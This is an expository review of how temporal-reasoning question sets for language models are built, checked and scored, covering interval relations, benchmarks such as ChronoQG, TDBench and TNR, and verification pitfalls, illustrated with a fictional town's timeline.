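Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the thirteen relations' F1 scores. Always answering "before" gives a precision of 0.607 and a recall of 1 on that relation, so its F1 is about 0.755. The other twelve relations score 0, so the macro-F1 is 0.755 ÷ 13, or 0.058.

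A few mistakes on rare relations can noticeably change this average. "Starts", "started by", "finishes" and "overlapped by" each cover less than 1% of pairs, but together they account for four thirteenths of the score.

| System | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Share of pairs answered | Accuracy on answered pairs | "Always before" on the same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.452 | 0.270 | 0.600 | 0.753 | 0.594 |
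| GPT-6-Luna | 0.350 | 0.215 | 0.481 | 0.728 | 0.620 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.328 | 0.128 | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.612 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 0.202 | 0.119 | 0.345 | 0.585 | 0.624 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.024 | 0.049 | 0.633 |
| Always before | 0.607 | 0.058 | 1.000 | 0.607 | 0.607 |

No model matched the accuracy of the "always before" baseline, although four clearly beat its macro-F1. On the pairs they answered, DeepSeek and GPT-6-Luna were much more accurate than the baseline. Those pairs come disproportionately from short passages, so the two right-hand columns don't show how the models would have done on the pairs they didn't answer.

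### Filling in the table

Most of the accuracy gap comes from badly formed tables. In DeepSeek's output, 18.3% of rows had the wrong number of symbols, and more than three quarters of those were off by exactly one. The losses were concentrated in the 33 passages with more than 40 events, which contain 39.5% of all pairs. DeepSeek answered 33.6% of the cells for these passages, and GPT-6-Luna answered 9.9%. Both models answered at least 96.8% of the cells for passages with 8 to 15 events. DeepSeek reached its output limit on 30.3% of the long passages.

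After seeing these results, the researchers wrote a more forgiving parser. It aligns a faulty row from the left and then from the right, and keeps only the cells that match in both alignments. Suppose a row should have six symbols but contains a dash, five "before" symbols and a "meets". Columns two to five must be "before" whichever symbol is the extra one, but column six could be "before" or "meets", so the parser leaves it empty. It then fills any gaps it can from the other half of the table.

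This raised DeepSeek's share of answered pairs from 0.600 to 0.836 and its macro-F1 from 0.270 to 0.301. Its accuracy rose to about 0.63, which is statistically indistinguishable from always answering "before". The low accuracy under the strict parser therefore resulted mainly from the output format. Someone building a question set could avoid this problem by asking only for a single ordered list of the 156 starts and ends of the 78 events, which would determine all their relations, although Sakhawat and colleagues didn't test this format.

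### Understanding the story

The models did much worse on some relations than on others, and the formatting problems don't explain the difference. DeepSeek's F1 was 0.65 for "before", 0.56 for "after" and about 0.4 for "during" and "contains". For "overlaps" and "overlapped by", no model scored above 0.07. DeepSeek labelled 24% of the gold "overlaps" pairs and 33% of the gold "meets" pairs as "before". Telling these relations apart requires the end time of the earlier event, which stories often leave out.

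Fine distinctions between temporal relations are also difficult in news. Sousa, Campos and Jorge (2026), in *Looking for the Bottleneck in Fine-grained Temporal Relation Classification*, trained small models to compare the starts and ends of two events and derived the relation from those comparisons. Their best system scored 70.1% on a standard set of news articles, a record for that set, but it never predicted "meets", "starts" or "finishes" because it gave too low a probability to two endpoints coinciding. The news set has no label for "overlaps", so it doesn't test whether the system would recognise an overlap.

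Flashbacks lowered accuracy even on simple before-and-after relations. The Velden passage mentions the flood, then goes back two years to when Stahl joined the council. If the event list follows the same order, both the story and the list present the later event first. In such cases, DeepSeek was right on 73.9% of the before-and-after pairs it answered, compared with 91% to 92% otherwise, and GPT-6-Luna's accuracy fell to 71.1%. Gemini did badly whenever the list put the later event first, even if the story told the events in order, so it may have relied on list order. Shuffling the list would be an easy way to test whether a model does this.

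Performance also fell as the number of events grew. DeepSeek's macro-F1 was 0.494 for passages with 8 to 15 events and 0.132 for those with more than 40. Missing rows explain part of this drop, but DeepSeek's accuracy on the pairs it did answer also fell, from 0.823 to 0.686. Once the researchers accounted for the number of events, the number of words made no significant difference. Passages with many events may also tell more complicated stories, so the size of the table may not be the only cause.

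### Consistent but wrong

A logically consistent table can still describe the wrong timeline. DeepSeek's two answers for a pair contradicted each other 0.3% of the time, compared with 37.6% for Qwen, but DeepSeek was still wrong on about a quarter of the pairs it answered.

The researchers also checked whole tables for contradictions. Their program turns each relation into statements about starts and ends, such as "the flood ended before the meeting started". If these statements together imply that a moment came before itself, no timeline can satisfy the table. Of DeepSeek's 242 tables with a complete upper half, 212 passed, compared with 19 of Qwen's 114.

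Repairing the contradictions hardly helped. A solver searched for the consistent timeline that kept as many of a model's answers as possible. The repairs changed accuracy on the answered pairs by at most 2.5 percentage points, and for DeepSeek by less than 0.1. Overall accuracy rose more, but only because the solver also filled the empty cells. Writing "before" in every empty cell worked better, giving DeepSeek an accuracy of 0.702 instead of 0.591. The solver had little basis for choosing which answers to change, because it had no measure of the model's confidence in each one. Repeated runs, as in *Beyond Pairwise*, could provide that measure.

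Failing to combine facts accounted for at most 4.4% of any model's errors on events at least two sentences apart, though Sakhawat and colleagues had expected it to account for many. For example, a model might know that Stahl joined the council before the flood and that the flood came before the meeting, yet fail to conclude that Stahl joined before the meeting. In most of the errors, the model had already got the necessary facts wrong.

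They conclude that the main difficulty is reading relations out of the text, and I think the evidence also fits a slightly different explanation.

A model that misplaces one event on an otherwise sensible timeline can get all of that event's relations wrong. In passages where DeepSeek made at least five errors, a single event accounted for 31.2% of the errors on average.

### Limits of the study

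All five models are cheap, and the whole experiment cost $8.84. Each model ran once, with one prompt, and the four with adjustable reasoning effort used a medium setting. The scores therefore don't show what the strongest models can do, and small differences between the models may be chance.

The gold relations have problems too. The researchers wrote the passages themselves, and each has only one annotation, so nobody knows how often two careful readers would agree. The gold tables for 32 passages contain the same contradiction: A meets B, B meets C and A meets C. In Velden, Roth's term as mayor meets Moen's, which meets Stahl's, but Roth's can't also meet Stahl's because Moen's six years lie between them. A model that correctly answered "before" for such a pair lost credit. Leaving out these passages raises DeepSeek's macro-F1 only from 0.270 to 0.290 and doesn't change the ranking, so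 the main findings don't depend on them.

### Dating events across several documents

A timeline often has to combine several reports, so a model must also choose the relevant events and recognise when two reports describe the same one. *TimelineAgent* (Min, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides this work among several language-model agents, which find events, select those relevant to a query, date them, remove those that didn't happen and merge repeated mentions.

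The researchers tested the system on 96 timelines of three kinds, covering events involving a person, company or product; one aspect of a crisis; and events related to a political pledge. The F1 scores below, all obtained with DeepSeek-V3, count both the dates and the order of events. For the last three rows, the researchers replaced one part of the system's work with the correct answers.

| Method | Person, company or product | Crisis | Pledge |
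|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with examples | 17.5 | 28.2 | 12.5 |
| TimelineAgent | 37.9 | 42.9 | 33.1 |
| With the correct events | 67.6 | 69.8 | 71.4 |
| With the correct dates | 55.6 | 52.4 | 41.0 |
| With the correct merging | 42.1 | 56.1 | 39.4 |

Dividing up the work helped a lot, but the scores are still too low to use the output as an answer key without checking it. Choosing the right events mattered most, as it did for TimeSET's annotators. Correct dates added between 8 and 18 points. DeepSeek-V3 is an older model, so a newer one might score higher with the same system.

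Dates assigned by human annotators also need checking. One article in the pledge collection, published on Friday 2 May 2025, reports that a bill had its second reading in parliament "this week". The annotators dated the reading to an unknown day in May, but three of that week's five working days fell in April. A question about the month of the reading could therefore have the wrong gold answer.

### How one wrong date spreads

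Suppose a model dates the Velden flood to spring 2003 instead of spring 2005. The passage puts Stahl's arrival on the council two years before the flood and the meeting with Moen a week after it. A program that calculates dates from the flood would therefore move these events to 2001 and 2003. Here is the effect on twelve questions, using only years:

| Question | Correct answer | Answer after the error |
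|---|---|---|
| In which year did the harbour flood? | 2005 | **2003** |
| In which year did Stahl join the council? | 2003 | **2001** |
| In which year did Stahl and Moen meet? | 2005 | **2003** |
| Who was mayor when the harbour flooded? | Moen | **Roth** |
| Who was mayor when Stahl and Moen met? | Moen | **Roth** |
| How many calendar years after the flood did the bridge open? | 1 | **3** |
| Who was mayor when Stahl joined the council? | Roth | Roth |
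| Who chaired the Harbour Board when the harbour flooded? | Moen | Moen |
| Did Stahl join the council before the flood? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the flood come before the bridge opened? | Yes | Yes |
| Did Stahl and Moen meet before the bridge opened? | Yes | Yes |
| Who was mayor when the bridge opened? | Moen | Moen |

One wrong date changes six of the twelve gold answers. The answers about order stay the same because the three events moved together and still come before the bridge's opening. If the model had misdated only the meeting, to 2003, just two answers would change: the year of the meeting and the mayor at the time.

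In a larger question set, each event can affect more answers. *Temporal reasoning for timeline summarisation in social media* (Song, Akhter and colleagues, 2025) presents 19,614 questions about the order of 668 events in 30 articles. Each question concerns two events, so an event appears in about 59 questions on average. Moving one event on the timeline would change only the answers that compare it with the events it passes, but there could still be dozens of those answers.

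A check for contradictions would catch the misdated meeting, because the passage places it after the flood. The misdated flood makes more answers wrong, but a check against the passage alone would miss it because the three shifted dates still fit together. Comparing the dates with the example graph would reveal this error, because Stahl joins the council in 2003 in the graph, not 2001.

When no such outside fact exists, a second person or model can date the events without seeing the first set of dates. The most useful dates to check are the ones the program uses to calculate others. In this example, checking only the flood's date would protect all six answers.

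Agreement between models is weaker evidence, since they can share the same biases. Sakhawat and colleagues found 665 pairs on which at least four of their models agreed on a label that differed from the gold table. In the most common case, with 182 pairs, the gold label was "meets" and the models chose "before". Some of these are probably annotation mistakes, but the models also tend to choose "before" too often, so a person would have to reread the passages to tell which labels are wrong.

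## Choosing facts so that the time condition decides the answer

A question can fail to test temporal reasoning even when every date in the graph is right. In the example graph, Karl Moen is the only person who chairs the Harbour Board, so a model could answer "Who chaired the Harbour Board in 2005?" correctly while ignoring the year. "Who was mayor when Velden Bridge opened?" is a better question, because the graph has three mayors and only one was in office in 2006, when the bridge opened.

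A program can tell these questions apart by working out the answer with and without the time condition. If the two answers match, the condition does not affect the answer. ChronoQG's generator makes a similar comparison at every step. The published algorithms behind two other large question sets, TDBench and TNR, pick dates at random and have no such check.

### Cleaning the graph

Some facts need to be removed before a generator chooses which ones to use. Liu and colleagues first sort ChronoQG's relations into three groups: those whose facts have a single date, those whose facts have a start and an end, and those to delete. They delete a relation if its meaning is ambiguous or if it mixes the two kinds of date. They also delete individual facts whose end date is earlier than their start date.

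Both faults are easy to miss because the program doesn't crash. If someone had entered Ines Roth's term as mayor backwards, as 2004–1998, Roth would never be the answer to a question about who was mayor at a given time, because no year is both after 2004 and before 1998. Mixed dates cause a similar error. If the graph held only the year Moen took office, 2004, and stored it as a period of zero length, the program would find no mayor for 2006.

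However, deleting a bad fact can cause a new error. Without Roth's entry, Moen is the earliest mayor left in the graph, so the program would name him as the first mayor of Velden. A generator that deletes a fact should also stop producing "first", "last" and "how many" questions about the same office.

Missing end dates are harder to interpret, because they can mean either that a fact still holds or that nobody recorded when it stopped. In *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) build TDBench from temporal databases, tables whose rows each have a start date and an end date, and treat a row with an empty end date as current. This is reasonable for an up-to-date list of heads of state but riskier for Wikidata, where an editor may have entered the start of a job and never added the end.

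The program also needs a separate rule for empty dates. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, comparing a date with an empty value gives neither true nor false, so the query leaves out the row. A search for everyone who took office by 2026 and left no earlier than 2026 would therefore miss the person still in office. Kim and colleagues use a separate condition for "current", which requires that the start date has passed and the end date is empty. The answers go out of date, but running the same query on an updated table produces new ones.

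Missing facts are the hardest problem to detect, and they mainly affect questions about the first, the last or the total. For an office with one holder at a time, a program can at least look for gaps between terms. The three mayors' terms run without a gap from 1998 to 2016, so a missing mayor in that period is unlikely. The graph lists only one chair of the Harbour Board, from 2002 to 2007, so it probably lacks the people who held the post before and after.

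Looking for gaps can't reveal a missing mayor from before 1998. The generator can avoid needing earlier records by limiting the question to a period the graph covers, as in "Who was the first mayor to take office after 2000?" An open-book test can instead ask for the earliest mayor in the list it supplies.

### Questions with one answer at any moment

A country has one president at a time but many members of parliament, so a question generator has to identify which questions have a single answer on a given date. Kim and colleagues find these questions with temporal functional dependencies, a concept from database theory.

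An ordinary functional dependency, written X → Y, requires any two rows with the same X to have the same Y. A table of presidents breaks this rule as soon as a second president takes office. The temporal version applies the rule only to rows that hold at the same time. For a table of leaders, the dependency

country, role →ᵀ name

means that each role in each country has at most one holder at any moment, although the holder can change. TDBench's generator puts the left side in the question and the right side in the answer, which gives "Who was the [role] of [country]?" with a time condition still to add.

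The question of who was mayor of Velden at a given moment has only one right answer, but a person can hold several posts at once. Moen was both mayor and chair of the Harbour Board from 2004 to 2007, so "Which post did Moen hold in 2005?" has two right answers.

The owner of a database normally declares its dependencies, and the rows alone can't prove that a dependency holds. The example graph lists one Council member, Lea Stahl, so the data fit a rule that the Council has only one member at a time. A real council has several, and the gold answer to "Who was on the Council in 2005?" would omit most of them. If a database has no declared dependencies, a TDBench user can choose the question and answer columns by hand, which requires the same knowledge of the subject.

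Coarse dates can also break a dependency that holds in reality, as they do for Roth and Moen in 2004.

### Kinds of question

The same few facts can support many questions. "Karl Moen, mayor of Velden, 2004–2010" could be used to ask about the person, the office or the dates. The time condition matters just as much. Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChronoSynth* that two questions with the same entities and relation can have different answers because one contains "before 2014" and the other "after 2014".

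Most questions in this field belong to one of seven kinds:

| Kind | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| When | When was Moen mayor? | 2004–2010 |
| Who at a given time | Who was mayor in 2012? | Stahl |
| Before or after | Who was mayor immediately before Moen? | Roth |
| Interval relation | Which mayor took office after Stahl joined the Council and left office in the year she left it? | Moen |
| Ordinal | Who was the second mayor to take office after 2000? | Stahl |
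| Duration | For how many years was Moen both mayor and chair of the Harbour Board? | 3 |
| Counting | How many mayors took office between 2000 and 2012? | 2 |

A question can state its time explicitly ("in 2006") or implicitly ("when Velden Bridge opened"). The implicit version takes an extra step, because the program or the model has to find the date first.

Questions can also combine constraints, in which case the order of applying them matters. The survey *Temporal Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2024) gives the example "Who was the first to request a meeting with Togo in 2005?" A program should select the requests from 2005 and then take the earliest. If it took the earliest request in the whole graph and then checked the year, it would usually find nothing. Similarly, the first mayor of Velden to take office after 2000 is Moen. A program that ranked the mayors before applying the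 date would pick Roth, discard that answer because Roth started in 1998, and return no one.

### What CronQuestions contains

Sun and colleagues developed a more detailed classification for their question generator, TimelineKGQA. It has four dimensions:

- the number of facts a question needs: one (simple), two (medium) or three (complex)
- the type of answer: a time, or something else such as a person
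- the temporal relation: Allen's thirteen relations, the union or intersection of periods, comparisons of duration, and rankings
- the operations needed: looking up a fact's dates, finding facts that fit a date range, turning a word such as "during" into a date range, and calculating with date ranges

For example, a question might be where Barack Obama studied during George W. Bush's time at Yale. The program looks up Bush's years there, 1964 to 1968, and searches for facts about Obama's education within that range. If the question used "before" instead of "during", the range would end in 1964.

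Sun and colleagues used this scheme to re-sort CronQuestions, the set of 410,000 questions that Saxena and colleagues built from Wikidata. *TempoQR* (2021), a paper about a system for answering these questions, gives the number of questions in each of the original five types. The table shows the sum of those figures across the training, development and test sets.

| Original type | Velden equivalent | Questions | Share | Closest class in TimelineKGQA |
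|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple entity | Who was mayor in 2012? | 106,208 | 26% | One fact, not a time |
| Simple time | When was Moen mayor? | 71,714 | 17% | One fact, a time |
| Before/after | Who was mayor before Moen? | 28,002 | 7% | Two facts, not a time |
| Time join | Who was mayor when the bridge opened? | 63,163 | 15% | Two facts, not a time |
| First/last | Who was the first mayor? | 140,913 | 34% | Three facts, either answer |

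The totals for one, two and three facts in the two schemes agree to within 524 questions, so the re-sorting mainly helps show which kinds of question CronQuestions lacks. The dataset has 654 templates, counting reworded versions, but no question has as its answer a time that must be computed from two facts, such as the number of years Moen held both posts. Its only rankings are "first" and "last", and its only time relations are before, after and during.

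Another concern is that a third of the questions are about what came first or last, while the underlying graph contains only some of Wikidata's facts. If the graph lacks a footballer's first club, the gold answer will be the second.

TimelineKGQA can generate the missing kinds of question from any temporal knowledge graph. It generates five questions about each single fact, two about the entities and three about the start, end and duration. For questions that need two or three facts, it is more likely to choose facts that are close together in time and entities that occur often. Sun and colleagues used it to generate 89,372 questions from the news events in ICEWS and 41,720 from the CronQuestions graph.

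They then used a search program to check whether questions that needed more facts were harder. The program wrote each fact as a sentence and ranked the facts by how close they were in meaning to the question, as measured by a language model from OpenAI. A search succeeded only if the facts the question needed ranked above all the others. On the ICEWS questions, the success rate was 0.660 for questions that needed one fact, 0.128 for two and 0.011 for three.

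These figures measure whether the program found the facts, not how hard the reasoning is, because no model tried to answer the questions. Some of the drop comes from the scoring rule. If the program had found each fact independently 66% of the time, it would have found both facts for 44% of the two-fact questions and all three for 29% of the three-fact ones.

The actual drop is much larger, probably because a question often doesn't contain the date that connects its facts. "Who was mayor when Velden Bridge opened?" closely resembles the fact about the bridge, but its wording is no closer to the fact about Moen's term than to those about Roth's or Stahl's. The search program would have to find the year the bridge opened and then search again.

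### Adding a condition only if it changes the candidates

Liu and colleagues build each ChronoQG question by narrowing a candidate set, the entities that could still be the answer. Their sampler works as follows:

1. It picks an entity and a relation, such as "educated at the University of Calgary", and collects everyone who fits. It continues only if there are between 5 and 50 candidates.
2. It chooses a shape for the question: a single link, two links from the same entity, or a chain of two or three links.
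3. It adds links to match the shape. A new link can lead from the current candidates to other entities, or it can remove the candidates that lack it.
4. It compares the dates of two facts in the question and keeps only the candidates whose dates stand in a chosen relation, such as "overlaps".
5. It accepts each link or time condition only if the candidate set changes, and it stops when one candidate is left.

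The lower limit in the first step leaves enough candidates for later conditions to filter. The upper limit keeps the search manageable. Liu and colleagues use chains of at most three links because few longer chains still have an answer once the time conditions apply.

One of their questions starts from the University of Calgary:

| Condition | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Studied at the University of Calgary | 26 |
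| Also studied at the University of Alberta | 4 |
| Started at Calgary first, and the two periods overlapped | 1 (Vikram Sabhaney) |

The time condition is necessary because without it this question would have four answers. A model that handled everything except the time condition would have to guess among these four people, and would be right a quarter of the time. The number of candidates left just before the time condition is applied is therefore a better guide to a question's difficulty than the 26 at the start. Liu and colleagues report only the starting numbers, which average between 5 and 20 depending on the source graph, the number of links and the number of constraints.

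In questions with several constraints, a later condition can make an earlier one unnecessary, so testing each condition only when it is added isn't enough. "After 2000" may remove some candidates at first, but it adds nothing once the question also includes "between 2005 and 2010". Liu and colleagues therefore apply each time constraint separately to the original candidates and compare the results. If every candidate that satisfies one constraint also satisfies another, and the second admits additional candidates, they remove the second. They discard the question if this leaves it with fewer constraints than intended.

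This comparison can still miss a condition that two others together make redundant. Suppose a question asks for a mayor whose term began after 2000, ended after 2010 and lasted less than eight years. A term that ended after 2010 and lasted less than eight years must have begun after 2002, so the first condition is unnecessary, although neither of the other two implies it alone. Removing each condition in turn and recalculating the answer would catch such cases, with only one extra query per condition.

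After rewriting and verification, ChronoQG has 16,011 questions in four sets, drawn from the CronQuestions graph and EventKG. The CronQuestions graph has 202 relations and EventKG has 662, but each question set uses only 72 to 88. Strict selection reduces variety somewhat, because a relation can provide questions only if its dates are consistent and it links enough candidates.

### Random dates and time windows

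TDBench takes a simpler route. For each row in a table and each temporal functional dependency, its generator writes an SQL query for the right side of the dependency, given the left. It then picks a random period and adds a condition based on one of Allen's thirteen relations, repeating this for each relation. If it picked 2001–2003 for the mayors of Velden, three of the resulting questions would be:

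| Relation to 2001–2003 | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| before | Which mayor left office before 2001? | No one |
| contains | Which mayor took office before 2001 and left after 2003? | Roth |
| after | Which mayor took office after 2003? | Moen and Stahl |

The dependency guarantees one mayor at any moment, but these conditions cover longer periods, so a question can have no answer, one answer or several. Kim and colleagues keep all three kinds of question and score them separately.

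Some randomly chosen periods don't affect the answer. If the generator picked 2003–2005 for the Harbour Board, the answer to the "contains" question would be Moen with or without the dates. This should be rare in a table where every role has had many holders. For a list of Netflix titles, one of their smaller sources, Kim and colleagues avoided the problem by using only titles that had been remade with a different director, because a title with one version has the same director whatever the date.

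A time condition that removes every candidate changes the answer, but it isn't always safe to use. "Who chaired the Harbour Board in 2009?" has no answer in the example graph, but the Board probably had a chair that year, so a closed-book test that counted "no one" as correct would be wrong.

TDBench uses temporal joins to create questions with several steps. A temporal join combines rows from two tables if they match on a shared column and hold at the same time, and the combined row holds for the period when they overlap. Joining a table of Olympic Games with a table of leaders by country pairs each Games with the host country's leaders at the time. This produces questions such as "Who was the president of the host country during the 1988 Summer Olympics?" Calling the event the 24th Summer Olympics adds another step, because the model must first work out which Games that was.

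Joins work well here because the Games last only a few weeks, and the host country rarely changes its leader in that time. Longer events often produce more than one answer. For example, joining Velden's mayors with Moen's time at the Harbour Board gives Roth for 2002–2004 and Moen for 2004–2007, so the question "Who was mayor while Moen chaired the Harbour Board?" has two answers.

TDBench's main experiments use 6,177 questions from Wikipedia data and 1,704 from other sources, including records of carbon taxes and UNESCO heritage. Its queries can also include counts, for example to find a president who has won three elections, but users have to add these questions themselves.

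Counting is central to TNR, a dataset that Qian, Zhang and colleagues built from ICEWS events between 2005 and 2015 in *Beyond Timestamps* (2026). Each of its roughly 94,000 questions is paired with a true-or-false claim about the same facts. The questions come from two procedures.

The first is a random walk, in which the program starts at one entity, follows an event to another, and continues for two to five events. It then hides the subject, object or date of the last event and makes a question from the rest. One such question is who used military force against armed rebels 327 days after media personnel made a statement to Georgios Papandreou, the Greek politician. The program searches the whole graph and counts every entity that fits as correct, so a model isn't marked wrong for giving another valid answer.

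The second procedure picks a random time window, keeps the events inside it and calculates a count, sum, average, minimum or maximum. The window is stated in the question either as two dates or by naming events. One question is which group the New Zealand police arrested most often between 9 June and 25 October 2007, and the gold answer is children.

Neither procedure checks whether the time condition affects the answer. If children were also the group with the most arrests over all eleven years, the New Zealand question would have the same answer without its dates. Asking for the number of arrests would be safer, because even one arrest outside the window would change the count if the dates were removed. Counts depend on complete data, but Qian and colleagues give the model 20 facts with each question, including those it needs, so the answer only has to match the supplied records.

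Averages raise a different difficulty, because the answer can depend on how months are counted. Another TNR question asks how many times a month, on average, the Pakistan People's Party made a statement to Benazir Bhutto between 4 September 2007 and 11 February 2008. The gold answer is 3.40, which fits 17 statements divided by five months. But the period lasts five months and a week, which would give about 3.2, and it includes days from six calendar months, which would give 2.83. When GPT-5 was asked to judge whether the average was 3.4, it found all 17 statements, divided by six and rejected the claim. Qian and colleagues count this as a reasoning error, but the question doesn't define a month. Asking for the total would have avoided the problem.

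### Testing questions about Velden

The example graph is small enough to check by hand. The second column of the table below gives the answer to the question without its time conditions.

| Question | Without the time condition | With it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was mayor when Velden Bridge opened? | Roth, Moen, Stahl | Moen | Keep |
| Who chaired the Harbour Board in 2005? | Moen | Moen | Drop, because the date changes nothing |
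| Who was mayor in 2004? | Roth, Moen, Stahl | Roth, Moen | Accept both names or reword |
| Who was mayor in 2006, after Roth left office? | Roth, Moen, Stahl | Moen | Remove "after Roth left office" |
| Who was the first mayor to take office after 2000? | Roth | Moen | Keep |
| Who was on the Council in 2005? | Stahl | Stahl | Drop, because the date changes nothing and the list is incomplete |

Some of the rejected questions need only small changes. "Who became mayor in 2004?" has one answer, Moen, because it depends only on when each term started. The fact about the Harbour Board becomes useful if the question gives the person and asks for the post. Moen held two posts in the graph but only one of them in 2003, so "Which post did Moen hold in 2003?" can't be answered without the date.

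Even the question about the bridge would fail ChronoQG's first step, which requires at least five candidates. A model that ignored the bridge and guessed among the three mayors would be right a third of the time. Adding Velden's earlier mayors to the graph would make guessing less effective without changing the question or its answer.

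## Wording the questions and checking the answer key

Once a program has a query and its answer, the query has to be put into English. If the wording changes the time condition, the gold answer no longer fits the question. Some researchers fill in fixed templates, which keep the meaning but often read badly. Others have a language model write or rewrite the questions, which makes them more natural but adds errors. In two temporal question sets whose makers checked a sample by hand, about one item in ten had a problem. At that rate, small differences between good models are meaningless.

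### Templates and rewriting

Qian and colleagues generated the TNR questions only from templates, two for each type of question. They accept less varied wording because, they argue, a language model might invent details or distort the reasoning a question needs. Templates are also easier to check, because correcting one template corrects every question made from it.

Awkward wording can make the results hard to interpret. The question about arrests in New Zealand from the previous section begins "Which organization is Arrest by Police (New Zealand) the most times", and its gold answer is children, who aren't an organisation. GPT-5 answered with the police. Qian and colleagues think the model picked a name that appears often in the facts, but the wording may also have contributed, since the police are the only organisation the question mentions. People with calculators and calendars still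 answered 96% of a small sample of TNR questions correctly.

ChronoQG's questions also start as templates, such as one that begins "Which entity has the relation 'educated at' to University of Calgary". A language model then rewrites them, making them 50% to 63% shorter, depending on the question set. The rewritten questions keep about 95% of the names in the templates. A missing name can be harmless, or it can mean the model dropped a condition.

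A rewrite can keep every name and still change the time condition. Liu and colleagues give the example of a question about someone whose time at a football club overlapped with a period under the manager Alex Ferguson. A model might rewrite this as "Who played for Alex Ferguson's team between 1996 and 2013?", which no longer requires an overlap. A similar change in Velden would alter the answer:

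| Wording | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which mayor took office before Moen became chair of the Harbour Board and left while Moen was chair? | Roth |
| Who was mayor between 2002 and 2007? | Roth and Moen |
| Which mayor took office after 2002 and left before 2007? | No one |

The first question describes Allen's "overlaps" relation. The second sounds similar but has two answers, and a reader who takes "between" strictly would read it as the third question.

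### ChronoQG's verification loop

Liu and colleagues try to catch such changes by having a second model answer each rewritten question:

1. GPT-4o-mini rewrites the template. Its instructions forbid it to reverse a time relation, drop a condition, reveal the answer or copy the graph's relation names.
2. GPT-5-mini, the verifier, answers the new question from the supporting facts. A program compares this answer with the gold answer, allowing for small differences in form.
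3. If the answers differ, an error-analysis model looks for the cause, which may be a mistake by the verifier.
4. A second rewriter receives the template, the failed question, the verifier's answer, the diagnosis and the facts, and tries again. If the new version also fails, the program discards the question.
5. A program searches each accepted question for the answer's name and any alternative names in the supporting facts. If it finds one, the question gets one more rewrite, and the program discards it if the name is still there.

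The last step catches questions that contain the name of the answer, but not those that only contain clues to it. For example, it would miss the TempReason question in which changing "46th Parliament" to "45th" gives the answer.

Liu and colleagues tested four models on 500 template questions to choose a verifier. The templates state the conditions correctly by design, so a wrong answer is normally the model's error. The group sizes below are those that fit the published percentages.

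| Facts compared | Questions | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two intervals | 284 | 52.5% | 75.4% | 88.7% | 90.1% |
| A point with an interval | 40 | 60.0% | 67.5% | 100% | 100% |
| An interval with a point | 25 | 76.0% | 84.0% | 88.0% | 100% |
| Two points | 151 | 66.9% | 78.8% | 96.7% | 98.0% |
| All | 500 | 58.6% | 76.2% | 92.0% | 93.8% |

GPT-5 was only slightly better than GPT-5-mini, so they chose the cheaper model. Comparisons of two intervals account for 32 of GPT-5-mini's 40 mistakes.

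A question can pass this check and still be wrong. If the verifier's evidence contains only Roth's term as mayor and Moen's time as chair, it would answer "Roth" to "Who was mayor between 2002 and 2007?" and the question would pass, even though the full graph gives two answers. Liu and colleagues also list the gold answer among the verifier's inputs, which could bias the model toward agreeing. GPT-4o-mini's low score suggests that it didn't simply copy the answer, at least in the trial. A stricter check would have another model turn the finished question back into a query, without seeing the original query, and run the new one on the whole graph.

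### Losing the hard questions

The loop can also discard good questions. If it keeps only questions that a particular model can answer, it tends to remove the ones that are too hard for that model.

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 correctly worded questions and the verifier can answer 920 of them. If filtering removes the other 80, the verifier would score 100% on the rest, assuming it gives the same answers again. A stronger model that could answer all 1,000 would also score 100%, so the eight-point difference between the two models would no longer appear in their scores. Filtering would also change the mix of questions. At GPT-5-mini's error rates, a single check would remove 11.3% of the sound questions about two intervals, but only 3.3% of those about two points.

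ChronoQG's error-analysis step may reduce this effect, because it can attribute a failure to the verifier instead of the question. The second attempt also helps. If the verifier's mistakes were random, only 0.64% of the sound questions (8% of 8%) would fail twice. However, a question that is hard for the verifier will probably fail again, or pass only because the second rewriter made it easier. Liu and colleagues don't report how many questions each step recovered or discarded, so the size of the effect is unknown.

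In *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025) used a similar filter on GTSQA, a set of general questions from Wikidata. They kept a test question only if GPT-4o-mini answered it correctly twice with the necessary facts in the prompt. If a paraphrase failed, they tried the original wording before discarding the question. Of 1,630 candidates, 1,575 passed as paraphrases, 47 passed in their original wording and 8 failed both ways. Six of those 8 were ambiguous, so the filter removed at most two sound questions.

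The same filter would probably remove many more questions from a temporal set. GTSQA's questions are easy once a model has the facts, but GPT-4o-mini failed 41% of ChronoQG's templates even when given them.

### How well models write questions

Liu and colleagues also tested how well models write temporal questions from scratch when given the facts, the answer, the reasoning steps and the time conditions. The main measure was BLEU-4, which compares the wording of a new question with that of a reference question. For each sequence length from one to four words, it calculates the share of the new question's sequences that also occur in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, with a penalty if the new question is shorter than the reference.

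The table shows the BLEU-4 scores of three models given only instructions, and of G2S-AE-RL, a system trained on questions like these.

| Model | CronQuestions graph, one time condition | CronQuestions graph, several | EventKG, one time condition | EventKG, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.458 | 0.288 | 0.410 | 0.328 |
| GPT-4o | 0.398 | 0.245 | 0.348 | 0.274 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.368 | 0.271 | 0.366 | 0.204 |
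| G2S-AE-RL | 0.523 | 0.351 | 0.467 | 0.391 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that models struggle to preserve time conditions, especially when there are several. Their examples of failures support this. In one, the question should have asked who received a Lithuanian honour "after Jerzy Bahr but before Krzysztof Krajewski", but the model left out the second condition.

The scores are weak evidence because BLEU measures wording, not meaning. If the reference question is "Who was the mayor of Velden immediately before Karl Moen?", replacing "before" with "after" changes the answer from Roth to Stahl, but the four shares are still 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 4/7. Their product is 0.25, and the fourth root of that gives a BLEU-4 score of 0.71, higher than any in the table. "Whom did Karl Moen succeed as mayor of Velden?" has the right meaning but scores 0 because it shares no four-word sequence with the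 reference.

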